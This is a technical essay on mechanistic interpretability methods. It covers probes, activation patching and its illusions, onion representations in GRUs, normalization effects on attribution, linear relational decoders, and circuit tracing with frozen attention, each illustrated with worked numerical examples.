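In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs caught in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to extend lists of moves with legal moves. It learned from 20 million games without any information about the rules or the existence of a board.

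To test whether Othello-GPT tracks the board, researchers trained a separate probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes these probes as two-layer nonlinear classifiers. They worked well and linear probes did worse, so Othello-GPT appeared to store the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then relabeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes recovered the board state almost perfectly. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, the accuracy of such probes rises from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the sixth.

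A little algebra shows why the labels matter. Let color be +1 for black and −1 for white, and let turn be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is "mine" when color × turn is +1, so

color = mine × turn,

where mine is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". If the network stores "mine" as a direction, that direction stands for black on half the moves and for white on the other half. A linear probe fitted to all moves at once can't use it to tell color. A two-layer probe can, because it can combine the direction with whose turn it is. The multiplication is in the translation from the network's labels to the researchers' labels, and the network's own storage is linear.

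The linear probe for color had still been right fairly often, which could look like partial success. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes with a decoder that receives only a record of who placed each disc and where, with no information about flips.

| Labels | Decoder without flips | Linear probe | Accuracy gained by adding activations to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 76.8% | 74.5% | −0.1 points |
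| Mine, theirs, empty | 80.8% | 98.6% | 18.0 points |

A linear probe trained on color labels does no better with the activations than with the record of moves alone, while one trained on relative labels also recovers flips. The color probe's 75% accuracy was therefore not evidence that the network tracks the board. A control task might not have revealed this, because the record of moves predicts color better than chance.

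*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the network keeps a second linear copy of the board. A new probe scored 99.4%, but after the researchers erased that probe's directions from the activations, a retrained probe scored 33%, no better than guessing among three states. This rules out another copy that a linear probe could read, but a nonlinear copy could remain.

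### Sequences stored by size

Unlike Othello-GPT, which turned out to be linear after a change of labels, some small recurrent networks have representations that no relabeling would make linear. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) present these networks as a counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store every concept as a direction. They don't dispute the weak version, which claims this only for some concepts.

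They trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. The state at the end of reading has to hold the whole sequence. All the networks could do the task, with accuracies from 95% for the smallest to 100% for those with 128 or more units.

The researchers first used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a separate subspace for each position. DAS learns a rotation of the activation's coordinates, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with their values from another input, and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's output matches what a proposed algorithm would produce after the same swap. Here the proposed algorithm stores the symbol at each position in its own slot, so swapping the third slot should change only the third symbol.

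When this failed in smaller networks, they tried a slot for each pair of neighboring symbols. Finally, they tested whether a network stores all positions in the same directions but at different sizes. The table gives the percentage of interventions that produced the right sequence.

| Units | One subspace per position | One subspace per neighboring pair | Same directions, size set by position |
|---|---|---|---|
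| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The test of one subspace per position is harder than the others because it swaps about half the positions at once. But the pair test changes only one symbol at a time, as the size test does, and it also fails in the two smallest networks.

Decimal digits work in a similar way. Suppose a network stores the digits 4, 7 and 2 as the single number 0.472. Replacing the 7 with a 9 only requires adding 0.02. Reading the middle digit is harder, because any linear readout changes ten times as much between 0.472 and 0.572, where the middle digit stays the same, as between 0.472 and 0.482, where it differs. To read the 7, a decoder must first identify the 4 and subtract 0.4.

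The GRUs do this with a direction for each symbol instead of a digit. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation, because the network peels off one layer at a time. As the network reads the sequence, the gates that admit new input close gradually and together, so each symbol is stored at a smaller magnitude than the last. As it repeats the sequence, it receives each symbol it produces as its next input, which lets it remove that symbol and expose the next one. Networks of the same size that didn't receive their own outputs learned linear storage. In networks with 1,024 units, the gates instead close sharply at different times, which leaves a separate set of units for each position.

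Gating makes onion storage nonlinear. Only small networks use it, apparently because they lack space for linear storage, which would need a separate direction for each of the 270 combinations of 30 symbols and nine positions. Onion storage needs only 30 directions, which fit in a state of 48 or 64 numbers.

Csordás and colleagues trained a more flexible, nonlinear probe to decode the whole sequence at once from the state of the 64-unit networks, but it failed, as did the linear probe. Probes that removed each symbol before reading the next succeeded. Someone who tried only the usual linear and nonlinear probes would have concluded that the state doesn't contain the sequence, even though the network reproduces the sequence from that state.

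The size-based intervention also works in the largest networks, which do have a subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that adjustable sizes can match the real pattern of gates closely enough for the intervention to work. At 512 units, the interventions based on each account succeed in more than 90% of their tests, so success alone doesn't identify the mechanism.

Onion storage suits tasks that use a sequence in order, but it can't provide access to an arbitrary item. Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs, but they suspect it could also occur in transformers, which have to fit very many features into a limited residual stream.

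### Roles multiplied by fillers

If a large language model's activation were just a sum of concept vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same activation, because sums ignore order. McCoy and colleagues argue that networks avoid this by multiplying a vector for each word (the filler) by a vector for its position in the structure (the role). Each product is a table of every filler entry times every role entry, and the network's representation is a linear transformation of the sum of these tables.

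Suppose cats is (1, 2), dogs is (3, 1), subject is (1, 1) and object is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (4, 3) | (−2, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (4, 3) | (2, −1) |

The first column is the sum of the two word vectors and is the same for both sentences. The second column shows who chases whom. Adding the columns and dividing by 2 recovers the subject, which is (1, 2), or cats, for the first sentence and (3, 1), or dogs, for the second. The subject can therefore still be read linearly, even though the network has to multiply to build the representation.

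McCoy and colleagues tested this by fitting such a formula to a network's activations, replacing the activations with the formula's output, and running the rest of the network. Behavior changed little or not at all in small networks trained to manipulate lists and in seven language models, including Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b. They also edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject's role to the object's. The network then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

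McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked when "scientist" was the subject. This suggests that the models combine words and roles systematically. A simple sum could also represent these combinations if each one, such as cats-as-subject, were its own concept, but that would require a huge number of unrelated vectors and would not predict combinations missing from the data.

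*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that separate linear probes can decode the board in Othello-GPT, although squares and colors are distinct concepts. The probes identify each square's state correctly but don't show how their directions relate to one another.

### A direction that borrows its effect

Because a probe can find information that the network never uses, researchers often swap a subspace between two inputs to see whether the output changes. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

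patched = original + (p′ − p)·v,

where p and p′ measure how far the original activation and the other input's activation extend along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can change the output exactly as expected even when v isn't what the network uses.

The paper's example is a linear network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

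Now take x = 1, where the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and patch in values from x = 5, where they are (5, 0, 5):

| What the researcher patches | Patched units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units, each in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

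The last patch changes the output to 5 without changing the unit that does the copying. Along this direction, the difference between the inputs comes entirely from the first unit, but the patch adds half of that difference to the second unit, which then changes the output. This never happens without the patch. Since every part of the network is linear, the mistake comes from the choice of direction.

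Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions to be common in MLP layers, because these layers have more hidden units than outputs and so have many disconnected directions. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem, and they validated a direction there by testing how it affected later components.

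They connect the illusion to editing facts in a model. A patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small change in the layer's weights, which could explain why other researchers had been able to edit a fact at layers that didn't seem to store it.

### The reply

The test for an illusion removes the disconnected part of v and checks whether the effect mostly disappears. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects correct directions.

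In the copying network, the correct direction is the third unit, (0, 0, 1). Changes along (0, −1, 2) don't affect the output, because −1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 0. So the correct direction splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching the whole direction gives the correct output, 5, while patching only the remainder gives 1.8. Because of this difference, the test would count the third unit as an illusion, even though it is the only unit that copies the number.

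Wu and colleagues also found the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the MLP direction reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names by 46.7%, but it produced the intended answer only 4.2% of the time. They point out that lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the gap without changing the answer. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair, so it might not work for any other pair. Wu and colleagues regard the supposed illusions as facts about the geometry of representations, which a good method should discover.

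The copying example shows that the test is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the network uses the direction between the first and second units. Replacing both units in full is a better way to test whether it does. That patch transfers all the information the two units carry about the input, and the output stays at 1.

### When part of a state outdoes the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) turned this comparison into a general check. It compares the effect of a learned direction with that of whole-state patching, which is ordinary activation patching at the same place and involves no training. Learned directions often have the larger effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of whole-state patching.

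The reason is mostly geometry. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, and let w be the gradient of the output. To first order, patching along d changes the output by

(w·d)(d·Δ),

and whole-state patching changes it by w·Δ. If the activation is split into directions at right angles, their effects add up to that of the whole. One direction can exceed the total only if the others push the output back.

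Suppose the activations for two inputs differ by Δ = (1, 0), and the output is the dot product of the activation with w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state changes the output by 1, and so does patching along Δ. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes the output by 1.207, because it also moves the activation by 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the inputs don't differ. Patching along the perpendicular direction would change the output by −0.207. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the new halfway direction still changes the output by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this form of the illusion.

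If the angle between w and Δ is θ, the largest effect of any single direction is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times that of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle just before the output, in tasks with two possible answers, and found a median of 79.7°. At that angle, a single direction could have up to about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

Whether a method finds such a direction depends on its training objective. The usual DAS objective rewards any increase in the model's confidence in the new answer. With this objective, median effects just before the output ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole state's effect across 14 models. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to match the whole state's effect, the median difference from that effect was 3%.

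The linear account works very well here. The angle, which can be computed without training a direction, predicted the largest possible effect with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. Little computation remains after this point, and most of it is linear. The predictions were less accurate for Gemma-2-9B, largely because it passes its final scores through a nonlinear function that limits them.

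### Opening attention through a learned direction

Deeper inside the network, the same linear approximation does not reliably limit how large a patch's effect can be. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the two kinds of patch at 18,221 places in six small models, and DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,894 places, at least one trained direction had a larger effect than the maximum the linear theory predicts, mostly through attention.

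A softmax can produce such an excess because a tiny attention weight barely responds until its score has risen a long way. Suppose a token's weight is α. Raising its score by s multiplies its odds, α/(1 − α), by e^s. When s is log(1/α), the odds become 1/(1 − α), which is close to 1 if α is small, so the token now gets about half the attention. For α = 0.001, log(1/α) is 6.9:

| Rise in score | New weight | Linear estimate |
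|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | 0.0020 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0040 |
| 6.9 | 0.50 | 0.0079 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.011 |

Let a be the gradient of the head's attention score with respect to the token's activation, and let Δ be the change that whole-state patching makes to that activation. Whole-state patching changes the score by about a·Δ, which is zero if the head doesn't respond to the difference between the inputs. Patching only along a learned direction can raise the score by up to ½(a·Δ + |a||Δ|). With a·Δ = 0 and |a||Δ| = 20, whole-state patching leaves the attention weight at 0.001, but patching along the best direction raises the score by 10 and the weight to 0.96.

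Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the role of attention by holding every later attention weight at its original value. This removed 58% of the total amount by which the effects of DAS exceeded those of whole-state patching, but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching. In one task, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review containing the word "cherished". At layer 10, patching the whole activation at that word produced 9% of the effect of swapping the entire review, while patching only the DAS direction produced 86%. With attention held fixed, the effect of the DAS direction fell to 9%. A map of DAS effects would mark this word as a major carrier of sentiment at layer 10, although the model carries little sentiment information through it there.

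The log(1/α) result assumes that the score itself changes linearly, and it applies to the first block after the patch. In the film review, attention to "cherished" rose mainly in later blocks. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that simpler measures predict where attention matters at least as well as this result does.

They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state beside every learned effect. Where patching the whole state has no effect, a learned effect shouldn't count as evidence that the network uses that place. Their whole-state patching covers only one or two regions of the sentence at a time, so it misses effects that need three or more.

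The comparison also measures only the size of an effect. In the copying network, patching the misleading direction gives the same output as patching all three units, so there is no excess to detect. A direction can also have an inflated effect and still be broadly the right one. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated reduced the gap between the names by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation. The contrast was much larger for their MLP direction, which reduced the gap by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer slightly widened it.

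### Any algorithm fits any network

Nonlinear maps could capture mechanisms that linear maps miss, but Sutter and colleagues prove that the test is meaningless if the map is unrestricted. They consider methods like DAS but replace the rotation with any reversible function. Under five assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves that task, some such function matches the two perfectly.

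The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can take on states that lead to every possible output. A sufficiently flexible function could therefore recover the input from the activation, run the algorithm itself, and choose a state that makes the network give the required answer. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has enough parts to match the algorithm's steps in order, and that the network performs the task correctly.

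Such functions could be learned in practice, even for networks that break the last assumption. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on the indirect-object task, using an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. A nonlinear map matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map became more accurate as the model did.

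Nonlinear maps can also hide useful findings. In a small network that compares two pairs of items, interventions using linear maps could manipulate the result of each comparison in the early layers but worked much less well in the third. With nonlinear maps, the interventions worked almost equally well in all layers, so the test no longer showed where the information was easy to use.

Testing on sentences with names that had not appeared in training exposed the problem, because the nonlinear map failed on them. An ordinary held-out set was not enough, because the maps generalized to new examples with familiar names.

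### Choosing a probe

Sutter and colleagues advise using a linear map if there is reason to think the feature is linear, and otherwise examining how accuracy changes with the map's complexity. They find the linear results on Pythia more believable but admit they can't justify this formally. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task.

If a linear probe fails, changing the labels is the simplest thing to try next, because it adds no capacity to the probe. In Othello, reversing the colors on every other move was enough to make a linear probe work. The new probe still needs a baseline that uses only simple facts about the input, because the relative labels, which mark each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, were also easier to predict from the record of moves.

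If no labeling works, a researcher can learn more from a nonlinear probe built for a specific mechanism than from a general-purpose one. For the 64-unit GRUs, the size-based intervention has 30 × 64 numbers for the symbols and 4 × 64 for the sizes, or 2,176 in all. The linear test has 2,016 free parameters in its rotation, plus others that assign dimensions to positions. The size-based intervention therefore raised accuracy from 0% to 87% with no more freedom than the linear one. When Csordás and colleagues fixed the parameters that let size change with position, accuracy fell to 21%, which ties the success to the proposed mechanism.

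Researchers should also train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and test it on words or names that were not in its training data. If the probe does equally well on the untrained copy, its accuracy is not evidence of anything the network learned. Researchers who use the probe's direction for steering or monitoring also need to intervene along that direction and compare the effect with that of patching the whole state.

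## Normalization and attention treated as constants, from 2021

Instead of training a probe, researchers can often study a transformer by holding its attention weights and normalization scales at their values from one run. Most of the remaining computation then consists of simple sums. Elhage and colleagues used this approach in 2021 to interpret small attention-only models from their weights. It correctly describes what passes through the network when these values are fixed, but it leaves out any component that works by changing them.

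### Crediting components with the output

A transformer's scores for the possible next words are called logits. To compute them, the model divides the final residual stream r by its size s and multiplies the result by an output matrix W. Since r is the sum of what all the components wrote, direct logit attribution credits a component that wrote the vector c with

credit = W·c / s,

where s keeps its value from the original run. For example, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model not to use a word can backfire, used such credits to compare attention layers with MLP layers.

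The credits add up to the true logits, but a component's credit can differ from the effect of removing it, because removal also changes the normalization scale s. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* defines a component's direct effect as the change in logits after subtracting its output c from the residual stream r and recomputing s.

Suppose the final vector has length 1 without a certain neuron, and the logits of three words are 4, 2 and 0. The neuron adds a vector of length 1.73, at right angles to the original vector and in a direction the output matrix ignores. The total length rises to about 2, since 1² + 1.73² ≈ 2².

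| | Size | Logits | Probability of the top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 |
| With the neuron | 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 |

The neuron's credit is zero for every word, but its direct effect on the logits is −2, −1 and 0. It makes the model much less confident without changing which word is most likely.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that the average gap between credit and direct effect for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small is 49% of the average direct effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). The researchers then replaced the changing size in each normalization layer with a constant, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model to compensate. The gap was exactly zero afterwards, as it has to be when the last step is linear. The change raised the loss on filtered test text by only 0.03 to 0.10 across four sizes of GPT-2.

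Scores with a large average gap can still rank the heads correctly. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) treats rescaling as the least serious omission of such scores, because it is about the same for every head at a given step. The paper treats ignoring later attention heads and MLP layers as more serious, because they can amplify or cancel what a head wrote. That is reasonable for heads that write toward particular words, but the neuron in the example would rank last by credit whatever the common scale.

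### Neurons that lower confidence

Real models contain such neurons. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) searched the last MLP layer for neurons with large output weights but little influence on any particular word. These are called confidence neurons or entropy neurons. In GPT-2 Small, they write almost entirely into about a dozen dimensions, out of 768 in the residual stream, that the output matrix barely responds to.

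To test whether the neurons work through normalization, the researchers fixed each one at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the normalization scale free to change and once with it frozen at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six confidence neurons in GPT-2 Small, freezing the scale removed much of the effect on the loss.

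If holding a neuron's activation constant changes the loss by 0.10 when the normalization scale is recomputed, but by only 0.02 when the scale is frozen, then 80% of the neuron's effect comes through normalization. Stolfo and colleagues found roughly this share for confidence neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2. The share was only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so the neurons in those models act largely by other means.

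One of the neurons makes the model's predictions less confident. When a passage repeats, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident about the next word. Holding this neuron at its average level from the first time through the passage reduced the entropy (spread) of the predictions by up to 70%. In ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

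The versions of GPT-2 without normalization provide a second test. Holding the three strongest confidence neurons at fixed values increased the loss in GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalization. However, fine-tuning alone had already weakened these neurons. The version without normalization was also overconfident, but the researchers suspect that this has other causes too.

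Removing normalization did not make attribution patching more accurate, even on the residual stream, where Nanda had warned of errors from normalization. Normalization is the only source of error in direct logit attribution, but this result suggests it is not the main one in attribution patching, which also has to pass through attention and activation functions.

### Ablations that normalization partly undoes

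Normalization can also hide a component's contribution when researchers remove that component. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's output on unrelated text. The logit of the correct word often fell by less than the head's direct contribution to it, an effect called self-repair.

If a head is in the last layer and nothing but normalization follows it, the change in the logit is

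Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·Δcredit,

where S and S′ are the normalization sizes before and after the replacement. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and replacing the head's output makes S 2% larger than S′. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Normalization has hidden 0.29 of the head's 0.5, because a 2% increase applies to the whole logit and not just to the head's share.

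The size tends to fall because a head that supports the right word usually writes in a similar direction to the other components. Rushing and Nanda examined a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. Replacing the head's output with its output from other text reduced the size on 91% of these tokens, and setting the output to zero reduced it on all of them.

Averaged over many layers and models, normalization compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Elsewhere in the paper, Rushing and Nanda describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head contributes 0.5 and normalization provides 0.15 of a total self-repair of 0.3, the share is 30% by the first definition and 50% by the second. Rushing and Nanda limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% before averaging, and advise treating the figure as a sign that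 the effect exists, not as a precise estimate.

Another part of self-repair comes from later neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. Removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by less than the amount attributed to the head. This could happen in a linear network.

In other cases, backup heads do the repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied the heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 Small's indirect-object task. The gap between the right and wrong names was originally 2.57, and removing the three main heads changed it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. To find the backups, the researchers measured how much more each head mattered once the main heads were gone. This measure ranked a random backup above a random other head 94.1% of the time. Freezing normalization was a useful control here. It made the backups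 stand out more clearly, so normalization was not creating them and had been partly hiding them.

### Linear decoders for facts

Researchers can also let normalization and attention respond and include their slopes in a Jacobian. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, did this to study how models recall facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". They asked whether one linear map could turn the model's representation of any musician into its representation of that musician's instrument. For each relation, they proceeded as follows:

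1. They took eight example subjects and recorded the activation s at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and the final activation o from which the model predicts the answer.
2. They computed the Jacobian of o with respect to s for each example and averaged the eight to get W.
3. They averaged o − Ws over the examples to get a constant b.
4. They applied βWs + b to new subjects, where β is a single scaling factor for the whole model.

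They tested 47 relations, and for 48% of them the decoder's top word matched the model's for most subjects. The decoder did well on country capitals and superlative adjectives. On company CEOs, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of dozens of the companies.

The decoders also predicted the results of interventions. Inverting W gives a change to the activation for Miles Davis that should make the model answer "guitar". Such edits produced the intended answer 81% of the time in GPT-J, on average across relations. The Jacobian therefore often gave the right direction even when the decoder did not reproduce the model's answers.

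The linear approximation was less successful at predicting the size of changes. The average match in GPT-J was 43% with β at 1 and 59% with β at 2.25. In the four relations for which Hernandez and colleagues report the comparison, activations changed between subjects 2.5 to 4.3 times as fast as W predicted. They point to normalization, which removes differences in scale.

A single normalization step can cause such an underestimate, but probably not one this large. For two vectors of equal length at an angle of 60°, the slope at one of them predicts 75% of the change toward the other, so the true change is 1.33 times the estimate. At right angles, it is twice the estimate. A ratio of 2.5 would require an angle of more than 100°. Repeated normalization, saturated attention and averaging Jacobians could all add to the error, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

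*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) explains the benefit of β without referring to normalization. The decoder's output is the average answer for the example subjects plus a correction for the new subject. If the correction is too small, the decoder gives nearly the same answer for every subject. Increasing β makes the correction larger.

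They also found that how well a decoder works depends largely on the subject's representation. In OLMo-3-7B, the decoder matched the model for 87.5% of country capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. To predict such differences, they computed Jacobians on the prompt "{} is known for", which mentions no relation, and checked how highly the resulting readout ranked the model's answer. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the decoder's success. Facts strongly associated with a name, such as a country's capital, are easier to decode linearly.

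A high match rate can also overstate what a decoder does, because the test checks only the first token of the answer. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer about where they studied began with "University", so a decoder could match it without identifying any university.

### An exact linear map for one input

Unlike the relation decoders, which are approximate but apply to new subjects, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) obtained a linear map that is exact but applies to only one input. The method writes each operation in the network as A(x)·x, where x is the input and A(x) is a factor that depends on it. For the SiLU function, A(x) is σ(x). For normalization it is 1 divided by the size of the input, and for attention it is the set of attention weights. Golden froze these factors at their values for a particular prompt and computed the Jacobian of the resulting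 network.

The result is one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's initial vector and adding the products reproduces the model's final activation with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of floating-point precision. This worked in several model families, including Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters. The ordinary Jacobian, which includes the slopes of the gates, attention and normalization, did not reproduce the activation.

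The precision confirms that the algebra is right, but it does not test an explanation of the model. Take the function x², written as x·x. If the first x is frozen at 3, the function becomes 3x, which is exactly right at x = 3 and wrong nearby:

| x | True value | Frozen map, 3x | Ordinary tangent at 3, 6x − 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 15 |

The frozen map predicts only half of the change for a very small step, because it treats one of the two factors as a constant. The tangent predicts small steps accurately but must include the constant −9 to reproduce the value at 3. Any function can be written as A(x)·x wherever x is not zero, by dividing its output by x, so the reconstruction could be perfect even if all the interesting computation happened in A(x).

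Golden states that the maps hold only at the input where they were computed and change greatly a short distance away. Golden argues that this matters less for language models because real inputs are separate words, not points between them. But replacing one word with another is a large step that changes the gates, the attention weights and the normalization sizes. Predicting its effect requires a new map, which comes from running the model on the new input.

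The maps can still suggest what a model is representing. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest output directions in the later layers of Qwen 3 14B corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "only", the last of which was the word the model predicted. Golden also took a map from the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the activations for other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This finite intervention shows that the map carries some information about the bridge, but these were pilot results with one example from each of three models, and some of the generated text made little sense.

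### Circuit tracing with frozen attention

In 2025, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, described a method for drawing a graph of how a language model reached an answer. The method replaces the MLP layers with transcoders, which are trained to produce the same outputs using a small number of active features that people can often interpret. It also freezes the attention weights and normalization sizes at their values for one prompt, so that each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. These contributions become the edges of the graph.

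Such a graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the attention head attended to the source token. Suppose a multiple-choice question has three options and B is correct. At the end of the prompt, a head gives the options scores of 0, 6 and 0, so B gets 99.5% of the attention among them, and the head copies its letter. The graph contains a strong edge from the letter B to the answer "B", but it doesn't show how the model identified B as correct, because that information affected only the attention score.

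The graph would also mispredict an intervention. If the question changes so that C is correct and the scores become 0, 0 and 6, B's share of the attention falls to 0.25%, but with frozen attention the letter B would still contribute as much as before. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their graphs can miss the most interesting part of a computation.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues addressed this later in 2025 with *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention score is the product of a query and a key. If normalization is held fixed and each token's activation is a sum of features, multiplying out the score gives one term for each pair of features:

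score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (query feature i) · M · (key feature j),

where the matrix M comes from the head's weights. In the multiple-choice example, most of the 6 might come from a pair consisting of "an answer is needed here" at the end of the prompt and "this is the correct option" at B. Researchers can then trace each of those features back through the graph.

This approach treats the product of query and key exactly instead of linearizing it. However, it explains attention scores, not attention weights, which also depend on the competing tokens. A pair that contributes 2 of a token's score of 6 may hardly affect the weight if the other scores are 0, but can determine which token gets more weight if another scores 5.

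### Replacement parts with the wrong mechanism

Even with attention explained, the graph describes the transcoders and not the original MLP layers. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example in which a transcoder produces the right outputs by the wrong mechanism. The original network takes the absolute value of each input separately, using two ReLU units per input:

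|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned this solution. Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, account for about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that responded specifically to this input and produced all three outputs at once, although nothing in the original network memorizes the input. The training penalty on active features encourages this, since activating one feature incurs a smaller penalty than activating three.

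The two mechanisms give the same output on the repeated input but different outputs when it changes. Suppose the memorizing feature is the only active one and has the value ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). At (1, 1, 1) the feature equals 1, and the transcoder correctly outputs (1, 1, 1). If the first input falls to 0.5, the original network outputs (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature also falls to 0.5, so the transcoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

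Linearizing both networks at the repeated input exposes this error. In the original network's Jacobian, each output depends only on its own input, while in the transcoder's, each output depends on all three inputs. Olah added a training penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, and the memorizing feature disappeared, although some remaining features were still slightly off. To avoid computing whole Jacobians, the penalty compares how the two networks respond to tiny changes in random directions.

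Olah describes the note as very preliminary and says that a transcoder might match the slopes without learning the right mechanism. It is also unclear how closely the Jacobians should match in a real model, where neurons take part in many unrelated features. The false mechanism here arises because the training data and the preference for few features favor a different nonlinear function, not because the network was frozen or linearized.

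### Gates that need no base point

Another option is to build networks whose gates are easier to analyze. A bilinear layer computes two sets of weighted sums from its input and multiplies them elementwise, with no activation function. Shazeer (2020) found in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* that transformers with bilinear layers predicted text better than those with ReLU layers and almost as well as those with the best gated layers.

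If a bilinear unit computes y = x·g, the effect of changing both factors is

Δy = g·Δx + x·Δg + Δx·Δg.

The first two terms are the linear estimate, and the third is the interaction it misses. There are no further terms, so one curvature correction makes the estimate exact for a change of any size. For the gate x·σ(g) with g at −6, the same correction missed about four-fifths of the change.

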